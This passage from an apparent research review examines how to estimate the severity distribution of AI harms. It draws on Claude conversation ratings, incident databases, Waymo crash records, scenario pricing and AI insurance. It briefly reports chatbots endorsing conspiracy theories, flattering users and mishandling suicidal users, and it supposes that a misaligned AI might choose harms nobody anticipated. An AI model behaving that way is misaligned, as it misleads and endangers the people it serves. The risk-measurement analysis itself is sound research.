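The sample leaves out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attachments, and OpenAI's coding agent, which could do more lasting damage than a chatbot. In a separate experiment, Williams and colleagues replayed about 120,000 of their coworkers' sessions with that agent. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems would risk the harms they wanted to forecast, so they had another language model imitate the responses of files, websites and other tools. When the imitating model had enough background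 material, a model asked to pick out the real session did no better than chance.

None of this yields an exceedance curve, because the 20 behaviours are not ranked by severity. Even within one category, a careless remark about self-harm and detailed instructions for suicide each count as one failure.

### Claude conversations graded by severity

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, did grade severity. They used an automated tool to rate 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude for three risks: that the user would come to believe something false, hand over a moral judgement to the AI, or let it make a personal decision against the user's own values. Severe risk was most common for false beliefs, at fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Of the conditions that could make such harm more likely, severe user vulnerability was the most common, at about one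 conversation in 300.

With a sample this large, chance is a minor source of error. If the rate were one in 1,000, the sample would contain about 1,500 severe cases and the standard error would be under 3% of the estimate. A much larger limitation is that the ratings measure the potential for harm visible in a transcript. They therefore cover the first factor in *R-BED*'s formula, the chance of a failure, but not how often harm follows. Sharma and colleagues found some users who had acted on conspiracy theories that Claude endorsed, and others who regretted sending messages it had written, but a transcript usually ends before any consequences appear.

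The curve also stops too early, because its highest grade, "severe", covers everything from a badly misled user to one who later dies. At this rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day could have up to 100,000 severe cases a day, and the grades don't separate the few disasters from the rest.

A developer who looked only at negative feedback instead of a broad sample would miss many of these harms, because users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for them. Among conversations that users chose to rate, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether Claude's behaviour changed or different users started leaving ratings.

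### Incident databases

Most public records of severe AI failures come from the press. Editors of the AI Incident Database collect news reports and group them into incidents, and the MIT AI Incident Tracker adds severity ratings. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analyses 1,498 incidents from the tracker, each rated from 0 to 5 on each of ten types of harm.

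For direct financial harm, 1,166 of the incidents have a rating of 1 and ten have a rating of 5. At most 22% of incidents therefore reach 2 or worse, and 0.7% reach 5. These are points on an exceedance curve, but only for recorded incidents. The low end is also hard to interpret, because a rating of 1 seems to include cases with practically no harm of that type. For example, an incident that harmed airline passengers and crew has a 4 for physical harm and a 1 for malicious content.

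Giudici and colleagues want to help regulators set priorities while treating severity ratings as ranks rather than measured distances. They calculate an index of how unevenly incidents are spread over the five positive ratings. Environmental harm has the highest value, 0.461, and the index would be 0.462 if every incident had the same rating. Environmental harm also has the lowest severity score of the ten types, so nearly all of its incidents must be at the bottom of the scale. The index is a poor guide to priorities because it is highest for harms that are almost always mild. Giudici and colleagues warn that a high value does not mean greater severity.

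Editors must also decide what counts as one incident. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Editors could enter this as one very severe incident or as a separate, milder incident for each family.

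#### A power law for press coverage

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) built a much larger collection, *RiskNet*, by using language models to find about 265,000 news reports of AI incidents and group them into 54,386 incidents. About 30% of incidents have a single report, and the largest has 151. The number of reports per incident roughly follows a power law with an exponent of 2.53.

The exponent of 2.53 describes the number of press reports per incident. Nobody has shown that coverage is proportional to harm, so the exponent can't serve as a tail index for losses. A celebrity deepfake may attract 100 reports, while a faulty benefits algorithm that impoverishes thousands of people attracts one. An insurer would want to know if losses did have a tail this heavy. If 2.53 is the exponent of the density, as is usual, the tail index is 1.53, and expected shortfall (ES) would be about 2.9 times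 value at risk (VaR).

It may not even describe press coverage well. Zhang and colleagues put a report into an incident only if it matched every report already there, because a looser rule had merged more than 260,000 reports into one incident. In a check against known incidents, the strict rule produced 476 groups where there should have been 351, so it splits some incidents. For each report, the software also ran two searches that returned at most 150 possible matches each. The largest incident has 151 reports, which suggests that the search limit may have cut off the tail.

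### How missing data bends the curve

Suppose AI systems cause 11,110 failures in a year, and journalists are ten times more likely to cover a failure if it is ten times more severe:

| Severity | Actual failures | Share covered | Recorded failures | Recorded at this severity or worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 100% | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 100 | 10% | 10 | 20 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 30 |
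| 1 | 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 40 |

The database's count of the most severe failures is exactly right, but these failures make up 25% of its entries and only 0.09% of all actual failures. The average severity is 278 in the database and 3.6 among all actual failures. Multiplying the database's average by an independent estimate of the total number of failures would overestimate the yearly loss by a factor of 77.

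If the chance of coverage grows in proportion to severity raised to the power b, recorded failures from a Pareto tail with index a have a tail index of a − b. With a true index of 2 and a b of 0.5, the recorded index would be 1.5, so ES would appear to be three times VaR when it is actually twice VaR. The distortion stops at the severity where coverage reaches 100%. An analyst could therefore fit the tail using only failures that nobody could overlook, such as plane crashes, but few AI failures are of this kind.

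Missing data on exposure, or how much the systems are used, adds a second error. Suppose that in the following year use quadruples, failures per use halve, and journalists cover twice as large a share of all but the most severe failures. The database would then gain 140 entries, up from 40, even though the systems failed half as often per use. The share of entries at the highest severity would fall from 25% to 14%, even though the actual mix of severities had not changed.

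California's collision filings offer a test of how well press reports track failures. Companies that test driverless cars there must report every collision within ten days and their mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these filings with the AI Incident Database. From 2019 to early 2025, the database gained at most four driverless-car incidents in any month, and none in 54% of months. The state received between 1 and 22 collision reports each month. The correlation between the two monthly series was only 0.12. Allowing for reporting delays raised it to 0.20, which was still not statistically significant.

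Abraham and colleagues also used each series to sort the months into phases such as "rapid expansion". The two series gave the same phase in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance. Dividing the database's incidents by miles driven turned a flat trend into a falling one, but the fall could easily have been chance (p = 0.27). No agency counts deepfake uses, so they estimated exposure from the popularity of eight software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. This popularity reflects developers' interest in the tools and may have little to do with how many fakes people make.

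The gap is much wider for private harms. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, looked for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged a US user's suicidal thoughts or failed to discourage them. The AI Incident Database had two matching cases for 2024, both suicides. Mengesha and colleagues used OpenAI's published figures and estimates of chatbot use to put the actual number at about 2.4 million in 2024 and about 4 million in 2025, the latter out of 12 million conversations about suicide or self-harm. On these estimates, the failure rate fell from about 60% to 33% while the number of failures rose by two-thirds.

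Those totals are probably too high, because Mengesha and colleagues took failure rates from OpenAI's tests on "challenging" conversations and applied them to every conversation on the subject and to every company's chatbot. But even if the estimate for 2024 were 100 times too high, the database would have recorded fewer than one case in 10,000. Both recorded cases were deaths, the kind of outcome journalists are most likely to cover.

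Mengesha and colleagues note that news-based databases over-represent sudden, dramatic events and under-represent slow, diffuse ones. A hiring system that slightly disadvantages a million applicants may never appear in them, however large the total harm. The recorded tail could therefore be too heavy for accidents and too light for discrimination.

New reporting laws will help regulators more than the public. California's law and, from 2027, New York's apply to a few developers and cover only security breaches, loss of control and catastrophic harm. Neither requires the reports to be made public. The European Union's AI Act covers more systems, but its reports go to different authorities, which don't have to combine or publish them.

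### Driverless cars

Driverless cars have the best data of any AI system that can kill people. Operators in the United States must report crashes to the federal road-safety regulator, and police and insurers grade crashes by injury. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, also publishes its mileage, which reached 271 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that files crash reports but uses no mileage, so it can compare the mix of crash types for driverless cars and human drivers but not their crash rates.

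Waymo compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. It counts every crash that its cars were involved in, whoever was at fault. The crash counts below follow from the differences and percentages that Waymo and its accompanying safety update give, so the two larger ones could be off by a few:

| Severity of crash | Waymo | Human drivers, same distance | Waymo crashes per 100 million miles (95% interval) | Reduction (95% interval) |
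|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 1.1 (0.2–3.2) | 95% (85–99%) |
| Any airbag deployed | 78 | 435 | 29 (23–36) | 82% (78–86%) |
| Any injury | 185 | 1,026 | 68 (59–79) | 82% (79–84%) |

The intervals assume that crashes follow a Poisson process and that the human figures are exact, so they are somewhat too narrow. The middle row, airbag deployments, is only roughly intermediate in severity, because an airbag can deploy without injuring anyone.

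Waymo's own crash rate is much less certain for more severe crashes. The top of the interval is 1.3 times the bottom for crashes with any injury, 1.6 times for airbag crashes and 14 times for serious crashes. An insurer could use this table to price minor injuries confidently, but would know the rate of serious crashes only to within about an order of magnitude. The comparison with human drivers is much more certain, because even the top of the interval is only 15% of the human rate.

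The estimated reduction in serious crashes has also changed more than the others. Waymo's earlier count put it at 92% after about 170 million miles, and Waymo (2026) put it at 94% after 220 million. The reduction in injury crashes was 82% each time. If the human crash rate per mile stayed about the same, all three figures for serious crashes are consistent with the same three crashes, none of them in the most recent 100 million miles. One more serious crash would lower the current figure from 95% to 93%.

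Earlier studies show that certainty about the tail grows slowly. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that a peer-reviewed analysis of about 57 million miles found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries. At the human rate in the table, that would mean about two crashes where human drivers would have had 12, with an interval of 40% to 98% for the reduction. Raising the lower end of the interval to 85% took almost five times as many miles.

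#### Did the severe crashes fall as much as the mild ones?

Serious crashes seem to have fallen more than injury crashes overall. About 5.7% of the injury crashes in the human benchmark caused serious injury or death, compared with 1.6% of Waymo's. If Waymo's injury crashes had been as severe as human drivers', about ten of the 185 would have been serious. Only three were, and a count that low would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. A defence that removed only mild failures would have raised the share of serious crashes instead.

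Other comparisons also found lower rates for Waymo than for human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* reports that over Waymo's first 7.1 million miles, its rate of police-reported crashes was 55% lower than that of human drivers, and its rate of injury crashes was 80% lower. An independent study of about 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, or 68% fewer, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports similarly large reductions in insurance claims.

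Some of this pattern could come from differences in reporting. Human drivers often don't report minor crashes, while a company under federal orders has to. Researchers correct the human figures for this, but if the correction is too small, Waymo's reduction in mild crashes is larger than it appears, and the gap between its reductions in mild and severe crashes is smaller. Deaths and serious injuries rarely go unreported, so this error affects the figure for severe crashes less.

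The severity of a crash also depends on much besides the software. Quartz (2026) reports that, according to analysts, Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. Waymo's human benchmark is also for surface streets, so the curve can't show how the cars would do on a fast rural road. Not every crash is a failure of the AI, either. The newsletter Understanding AI reviewed 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes and found that the one most clearly Waymo's fault involved a detached wheel. An exceedance curve for the software alone would be lower, but to draw it, someone would have to assign blame for each crash.

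#### How many miles it takes to judge deaths

In 2016 the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. Human drivers in the United States then had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

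Waymo has almost reached the first of these distances, mostly by carrying passengers. At its recent pace of about 50 million miles a quarter, it would need more than 40 years to reach the second. If its cars are safer than human drivers, 96 deaths would take even longer to accumulate.

Waymo's published categories combine deaths with serious injuries, so the curve has no separate point for deaths. Even if it had one, 271 million miles would be too few to compare death rates with much confidence. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a more recent human rate of 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles, or 3.6 deaths over the same distance. If the fleet had no deaths, the upper bound on its death rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, just below the human rate. A single death, even one caused by another driver, would raise the bound to 1.7. The human rate is known much more precisely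 because human drivers cover about 3.2 trillion miles a year, but it is a national rate that includes motorways and country roads, so it isn't a fair benchmark for city taxis.

Software updates make the problem worse. The 271 million miles cover many software versions over several years. An analyst who trusted only the latest quarter would have about 50 million miles, over which human drivers would have had about 11 serious crashes. Even if Waymo had none, the 95% upper bound would be 28% of the human rate. The full record gives a bound of 15%, but that bound applies to the current version only if the older versions were no safer.

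The Poisson intervals also assume that crashes happen independently. Thousands of Waymo's cars run the same software, so a faulty update or a cyberattack could make many of them crash on the same day, whereas human drivers make their mistakes separately. Such a failure would be a single event far larger than any in the table. The record contains no such event, but a fleet receives far fewer updates than it drives miles, so 271 million miles is much weaker evidence about the risk of a bad update than about the risk of an ordinary crash.

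## Expert judgement: scenario models and insurance

Most kinds of AI catastrophe have never happened, so an analyst must use judgement to estimate their rates and losses for an exceedance curve. The analyst can borrow a distribution from a similar process, or write disaster scenarios and ask experts to estimate the rate and loss for each. Both methods produce a complete curve, but its severe end depends mostly on what the experts assume.

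### Borrowing a distribution

Perrier calls a borrowed distribution a lookalike. The analyst can add a heavy tail to data from older machines, as in Perrier's example of warehouse robots. Or the analyst can start with the old distribution unchanged, refit it as data arrives, and switch to a heavier-tailed one if it no longer fits well.

Perrier illustrates this with an invented delivery business that has three stages: forecasting demand, picking goods and delivering them. Without AI, forecast errors have a standard deviation of 15%, picking takes 10 units of time on average and delivery takes about 3. AI cuts the standard deviation to 10% and the usual picking time to 8, but gives each stage a small chance of an unusual failure.

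A simulation repeatedly draws a result for each stage and combines the results, which requires an assumption about how the stages affect each other. One version uses a copula, a function that joins separate distributions so that, for example, bad forecasts tend to come with slow picking. The other uses a Markov chain, in which the business moves between normal operation, minor failure and major failure with set probabilities.

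| Model | Use of AI | Mean | 95% VaR | 95% ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copula | None | 13.0 | 42.8 | 50.5 |
| Copula | Picking only | 10.9 | 37.8 | 44.8 |
| Copula | All stages | 11.8 | 30.6 | 63.1 |
| Markov chain | None | 39.6 | 91.4 | 129.8 |
| Markov chain | Picking only | 40.4 | 127.6 | 165.6 |
| Markov chain | All stages | 43.9 | 166.6 | 210.8 |

In the copula model, using AI at every stage cuts value at risk (VaR) by 29% but raises expected shortfall (ES) by 25%. A manager who looked only at VaR would approve a change that increased the average loss on the worst days. In the Markov model, the same change raises VaR by 82% and ES by 62%. Perrier presents the numbers as hypothetical, and no data favours one model over the other.

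The copula model also shows how easily an assumed tail can go wrong. Its averages match a sum of the three stages, so it adds a percentage error to two durations, and much of the fall in VaR follows from the assumed improvement in forecasting. Perrier intends the rare forecasting failures to be extreme, but the distribution chosen for them has an average of 3.7, less than half the average size of an ordinary error with AI (about 8). Anyone who knows the delivery business could spot this mistake, but nobody has comparable experience of AI catastrophes.

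New data would correct the assumed rate of failure much sooner than the assumed severity. If the robots failed badly on 2% of days, there would be a 95% chance of seeing at least one such failure within 150 days. But a few such failures would give little information about how bad the worst one could be.

### Pricing disasters that have not happened

Some catastrophes have no obvious analogue. *Dark Speculation* divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined and those that nobody has imagined. It proposes a repeated exercise to move events from the third group into the second. In each round, an agency writes a detailed scenario, and a separate group of underwriters estimates the scenario's yearly rate and the loss it would cause. The agency then adds the scenario to its running estimate of total risk and publishes both the scenario and the updated estimate.

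The United States already runs part of this exercise for terrorism. Its Terrorism Risk Insurance Program asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive material over Atlanta, and specified the street corner, the time and the wind. With those details, an insurer can look up the buildings and workers it covers in the affected area. *Dark Speculation* describes a similar scenario for AI, in which a terrorist uses a model to design a nerve agent and exposes 5,000 subway passengers to it. The Atlanta exercise asked only for losses, but *Dark Speculation* also calls for the yearly rate of such an event, which is much harder to estimate.

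Once underwriters have priced the scenarios, the curve follows by addition, as it does for simulated hurricanes. Suppose they price three:

| Loss | Yearly rate | Yearly rate of this loss or worse | Contribution to average yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | 1 in 2,000 | 0.05% | $100 million |
| $10 billion | 1 in 200 | 0.55% | $50 million |
| $1 billion | 1 in 50 | 2.55% | $20 million |

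The average yearly loss is $170 million, and more than half of it comes from the rarest scenario. If another panel put that scenario's rate at 1 in 200, the average would rise to $1.07 billion.

A useful rate also has to cover a whole family of similar attacks, because a bomb at exactly that corner in Atlanta at exactly that time has almost no chance of happening. If two scenarios belong to the same family, adding their rates counts the same risk twice. *Dark Speculation* accepts that the categories must not overlap, but two teams of writers could easily draw the boundaries differently.

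### How expert uncertainty multiplies

Experts often find it easier to estimate the steps that lead to a loss than the loss itself. For AI-assisted cybercrime, a simple chain would be:

yearly loss = groups of attackers × attempts per group × chance of success × loss per success

Suppose the experts' central estimates are 100 groups, 50 attempts a year by each group, a 2% chance of success per attempt and a loss of $500,000 per successful attack. That gives 100 successful attacks and a loss of $50 million a year. If the experts think AI would double both the number of attempts and the chance of success, the annual loss rises to $200 million, of which $150 million is due to AI.

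Suppose that, for each of the four factors, the experts' 90% range runs from a third of the central estimate to three times it. If their errors are independent and roughly log-normal, the 90% range around the original $50 million estimate runs from about $5.6 million to $450 million. If the experts are too optimistic or too pessimistic about every factor at once, the loss could be anywhere from $0.6 million to $4 billion. An exceedance curve needs further judgements, including how much losses vary between attacks and how often one flaw lets attackers into many firms.

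Published estimates of losses from cyber disasters vary widely too. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) notes that estimates from earlier scenario studies ranged from 0.2% to 2% of gross domestic product (GDP), probably because the studies shared no common method. A later study ran six extreme scenarios through a single economic model and found losses from $0.7 billion to $35 billion. That range reflects differences between the scenarios and doesn't show how often any of them would happen.

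### Unimagined events and false precision

The obvious objection to these curves is that they leave out every disaster nobody thought of, while their exact figures make the risk look fully measured. *Dark Speculation* concedes much of this. People who have priced many scenarios may become overconfident and underestimate the remaining risk. Writers may favour events that are dramatic or resemble the past. A misaligned AI system might even prefer harmful actions that nobody had imagined, since people would be less prepared for them.

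The reply is that a curve based only on past events leaves out even more. Suppose an analyst who doesn't use scenarios notices only a fraction π of an imagined risk, which has a yearly rate λ and an average loss ξ. The analyst then underestimates the average yearly loss by:

(1 − π) × λ × ξ

For the $200 billion scenario above and a π of 0.2, the shortfall is $80 million a year. *Dark Speculation* argues that even biased scenarios are better than none, provided they are new.

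The formula overstates the benefit of adding scenarios because it measures the shortfall against the underwriters' estimate instead of the true risk. A fuller version allows for errors in the underwriters' loss estimates but assumes they average zero. Suppose a scenario's true cost is $10 million a year and the underwriters estimate $100 million. Leaving the scenario out understates the total by $10 million, while including it overstates the total by $90 million. Adding a scenario improves the total only if the underwriters' error is smaller than the risk that would otherwise be missing, and nobody can check this for an event that has never happened.

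Separating the writers from the underwriters is meant to prevent such overestimates. Underwriters who did not write a frightening story may find it easier to give it a low probability. This should help with exaggeration by individual writers, but less with fears that both groups share. *Dark Speculation* also recommends diverse teams of writers and keeping some scenarios secret from AI systems. Neither measure estimates the rate of unimagined events, which the model treats as fixed but unknown. The curve therefore shows only the estimated risk from the listed scenarios, which could be far below the total risk from AI.

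A better argument for writing scenarios is that they can show how to prevent a disaster. In the subway example, security agencies could look for suspicious requests to AI models and then check laboratories for the necessary materials. Those measures could work even if the underwriters' probability estimate was wrong by a factor of 100.

### When every customer fails at once

An insurer can estimate each customer's risk well and still get the tail wrong if it misjudges how often customers fail together. Suppose it covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance of an AI failure per year. If the failures are independent, about ten firms fail each year. If all 1,000 depend on one model and fail only when it does, they all fail together in one year out of 100. The third row of the table combines the two cases. Each firm has a 0.9% chance of its own failure, and a shared fault hits all of them one year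 in 1,000.

| Failures among 1,000 firms | Yearly average | 99% VaR | 99% ES | Chance of a year with none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10 | 18 | 19 | 0.004% |
| All shared | 10 | 0 | 1,000 | 99% |
| One-tenth shared | 10 | 17 | 116 | 0.01% |

If only a tenth of the risk is shared, ES rises sixfold and VaR falls slightly. If each failure costs the insurer $10 million, expected claims are about $100 million a year in every row. A shared fault would cost $10 billion, about 100 years of expected claims.

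A few years of claims would hardly help an insurer tell the first row from the third. With one-tenth of the risk shared, there is a 99.5% chance that no shared fault occurs in five years, and the yearly number of failures would then look almost the same as if the failures were independent.

Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of AI deployments and three cloud providers run about 60% of the computing. In 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and the company reversed it about a week later. A fault like this reaches every business that uses the model. Even without a faulty model, a court ruling that expands liability for AI could raise claims from every customer, and an attack could spread from one company's agents to another's.

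Each provider runs several families of models, and most developers of AI applications keep a backup from another provider, which reduces the risk. A backup helps during an outage, but it helps less when a model keeps running and gives plausible wrong answers, because nobody knows to switch. Researchers have demonstrated attacks that could affect almost all AI agents, but Trout and colleagues know of none that has caused a major loss. The size of the shared part therefore remains a matter of judgement.

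Insurers cover some shared disasters, such as hurricanes. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* that an AI model failure is harder to insure because there is no equivalent of wind speed for measuring its severity. They also regard the maximum loss as practically unlimited, since the number of customers keeps growing. A model fault can reach customers in every region and industry, whereas a hurricane in Florida leaves most of an insurer's customers elsewhere unharmed.

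### One power law for small and large cyber events

Cyber insurance offers the closest thing to data on shared failures, because one flaw in widely used software can hit thousands of firms. Henderson and colleagues define a cyber catastrophe as an event with several victims and an economic loss of at least $1 billion. A recent catalogue with a slightly lower threshold lists only 24 in 30 years, too few to fit a tail reliably. The researchers therefore looked for smaller events with at least two victims, which they call "cyber kittens".

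They used Google's Gemini to sort insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and found more than 150 such events. The claims also included four catastrophes, among them the theft of data through the file-transfer program MOVEit and the outage caused by a faulty CrowdStrike update. Because deductibles and policy limits make insurance payments a poor measure of economic loss, they measured size by the number of organisations that filed claims, adjusted for the number of claims in the data from each year.

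The sizes fit a power law with a tail index of 0.74, which means an event ten times larger is about 5.5 times rarer. If dollar losses followed the same law, their average would be infinite, as it is for any tail index of 1 or less.

To estimate how often larger events would happen, Henderson and colleagues refitted the law to 10,000 random resamples of the data:

| Size compared with MOVEit | Average return period | Standard deviation across fits |
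|---|---|---|
| Same size | 4.2 years | 2.9 years |
| 10 times | 28 years | 40 years |
| 100 times | 206 years | 621 years |
| 1,000 times | 906 years | 4,486 years |

They value MOVEit at up to $2 billion, so an event 100 times larger would cost about $200 billion and happen once every 206 years on average. For every event size above MOVEit's, the spread between fits is larger than the average.

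Averaging return periods also makes the risk look smaller than it is. If half the fits gave 50 years and half gave 362, the average return period would be 206 years, but the average yearly rate, which an insurer's expected claims depend on, would be 1 in 88.

The last row of the table appears to contain an error. An average of return periods over many power laws must grow by at least as large a factor from 100 to 1,000 times as it does from 10 to 100 times. It grew by a factor of 7.4 in the earlier step, so the last figure should be at least 1,500 years.

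#### Do small and large events follow the same law?

The extrapolation assumes that catastrophes and smaller events come from one distribution. Some evidence supports this. All four catastrophes were among the ten largest events by number of victims, and the power law passed a standard goodness-of-fit test (p = 0.52; a value below 0.1 would be evidence against it). But nearly all the events in that test were small, and four catastrophes are too few to show whether large events follow the same slope. A log-normal distribution, whose tail eventually falls faster, fitted about as well. Henderson and colleagues kept the power law because they wanted a worst-case estimate.

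The historical record is a harder test for the fit, which predicts about one event ten times the size of MOVEit every 28 years. With MOVEit valued at $1 billion, the catalogue contains nine such events between 1998 and 2026. If the prediction were right, nine or more would occur in about one in a million 28-year periods.

Henderson and colleagues reply that 82% of the losses in the catalogue occurred between 1998 and 2004. With CrowdStrike's loss of $1.7 billion as the benchmark, only one event since 2005 was ten times larger. That agrees with the fit, but only after leaving out the worst years. If losses in the early internet did follow a different distribution, the distribution has already changed once, and AI could change it again.

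Converting victims into dollars is another weak point. The researchers mention evidence that the loss per stolen record falls as data breaches get larger. If the total loss grew only as the number of victims to the power 0.7, an event with 100 times as many victims would cost 25 times as much, or $50 billion instead of $200 billion. The tail index for dollars would be 0.74/0.7, or 1.06, so the average loss would be finite.

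The claim that one law covers both small and large events is therefore plausible but unproven, and too uncertain to use for pricing a $200 billion event. The method may still be useful for AI, because insurers could search their claims for small events in which one model's fault hit several customers. Counting those events would at least replace a guess about how often failures are shared.

### Exclusions, limits and catastrophe cover

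In March 2026, Trout and colleagues estimated that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in "silent" cover, meaning policies that don't mention AI. Insurers have started to remove this cover. Since January 2026, any US insurer that uses the standard forms of the data company Verisk has been able to add an exclusion for generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley has filed a much broader exclusion for several kinds of liability policy.

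Other insurers have begun to sell explicit AI cover. Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found some public indication of the insurer's position for 461 of the possible pairings. Insurers claimed to cover the threat in 53% of these, excluded it in 20% and were unclear in 28%. These figures come largely from marketing material, so the share in which insurers would pay is probably lower. None of the products covered the combined losses of many customers when one provider's model fails.

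Insurers also cap what each policy pays, typically at tens of millions of dollars. These caps limit the loss from any one customer, but a failure shared by all customers could still cost an insurer with 1,000 policies capped at $25 million each a total of $25 billion. Insurers therefore exclude large-scale outages at the companies that supply the models. This removes those outages from the tail of the insurer's exceedance curve, but its customers still bear the losses.

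Trout and colleagues estimate that catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars would strain private insurers without exceeding their capacity. They consider private insurers practically unable to cover much larger ones, such as a pandemic started with an AI-designed pathogen or the collapse of critical infrastructure. The lead author works for a company that sells AI insurance and would benefit from a larger market, but the limit on private capacity is a reason to involve governments as well.

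Henderson and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that a $200 billion cyber event would not cripple the global insurance market, because two natural disasters in the past 20 years cost at least that much. But those costs are total economic losses, and insurers pay only part of them. Insurers have also spent decades building up capital and reinsurance for hurricanes.

For losses beyond private capacity, Trout and colleagues propose separate catastrophe cover in layers, modelled on American nuclear insurance. After a nuclear accident, ordinary insurers pay roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry as a whole pays about the next $13 billion, and the government is responsible for losses above that. For AI, the middle layer could be a mutual, an insurer owned by the AI developers it covers. Catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose money if a specified disaster happens, could add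 some capacity, but they provide only about 0.5% of the cover in the cyber market. Leung and colleagues also point out that nobody has found a suitable trigger for AI. A trigger based on an outage at a model provider, for example, may not match its customers' losses.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that governments should require the main developers to buy catastrophe cover, ideally from a specialised mutual. Without this cover, a company has little financial reason to prevent losses beyond its own assets. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the company's own expected loss is only $100 million.

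Insurance could also make developers less careful, because someone else would pay for their mistakes. Trout expects a mutual to counter this through inspections and shared safety research, since its members would pay for each other's accidents. But premiums would reflect only harm below the policy limit, so a mutual that paid at most $20 billion would give its members little reason to distinguish a $50 billion disaster from a $1 trillion one.

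The size of a disaster also depends on which losses the analyst counts, and a curve of insured losses would omit the effects of a wider economic slowdown. Trout and colleagues estimate that direct damage of about $100 billion could reduce US GDP by several trillion dollars over five years if it caused such a slowdown. Insurers could make the slowdown worse by suddenly withdrawing cover, as they did for terrorism after September 11, 2001. Airlines then grounded planes and developers halted construction because their loans or leases required insurance.

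### From a curve to a decision

An insurer can use an exceedance curve to set a premium or decide how much capital to hold. Safety regulators measure severity in deaths, which makes the curve an F-N (frequency-number) curve, and compare it with a criterion line on the same chart. A plant fails the criterion if its curve rises above the line at any point, even if its average number of deaths is low.

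The idea goes back to Frank Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, who proposed such a line for nuclear reactors in 1967, with the amount of radioactive iodine released in place of deaths. The Dutch guideline for hazardous industrial sites is:

maximum yearly frequency of accidents with N or more deaths = 0.001/N²

An accident with ten times as many deaths must therefore be 100 times rarer. With N in place of N², it would only have to be ten times rarer. The squared version reflects a judgement that one accident with 100 deaths is worse than ten accidents with ten deaths each.

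Suppose experts estimated the following rates for an AI system that controls industrial equipment:

| Deaths | Dutch limit per year | Estimated rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 2 million |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in a billion | 1 in 20 million |

The system meets the limit at ten deaths but exceeds it fivefold at 100 and 50-fold at 1,000. A defence that prevented 90% of the accidents with 10 to 99 deaths would cut the total number of accidents by about 80%, but the system would still exceed the limit at 100 and 1,000 deaths. A criterion line therefore gives a developer a reason to reduce severe failures, which a target for the overall failure rate might not do.

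*Dark Speculation* applies a simpler version of this idea to frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose systems. Its model includes a "red line", the estimated loss above which a regulator would ban or delay a system. This single threshold is easier to use than a criterion line, but one exaggerated scenario can push the total estimated loss over it. *Dark Speculation* therefore warns regulators against imposing the strictest response solely because someone has imagined a world-ending scenario.

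A criterion line limits the influence of such a scenario to one part of the chart, but it is hard to apply to AI. The Dutch limit applies to one site, while a single AI model may run in millions of places, so regulators would have to decide whether to set the limit for a model, a company or the whole industry. A limit for each product would have the same loophole as a cap on VaR, because a developer could split one risky system into many.

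At its far end, the line also sets limits that no test or expert panel could show an AI system meets. If the Dutch formula were extended to the deaths of all eight billion people, it would require a yearly probability below about 2 in 10<sup>23</sup>.

Even at 100 deaths, the decision can depend on how the regulator treats disagreement between experts. In the example, the central estimate was 1 in 2 million. If the experts' estimates ranged from 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 20 million, the system would meet the limit under the most optimistic estimate and exceed it 50-fold under the most pessimistic. A regulator would have to choose in advance which estimate to use, and how much evidence a developer must provide before using a lower one.
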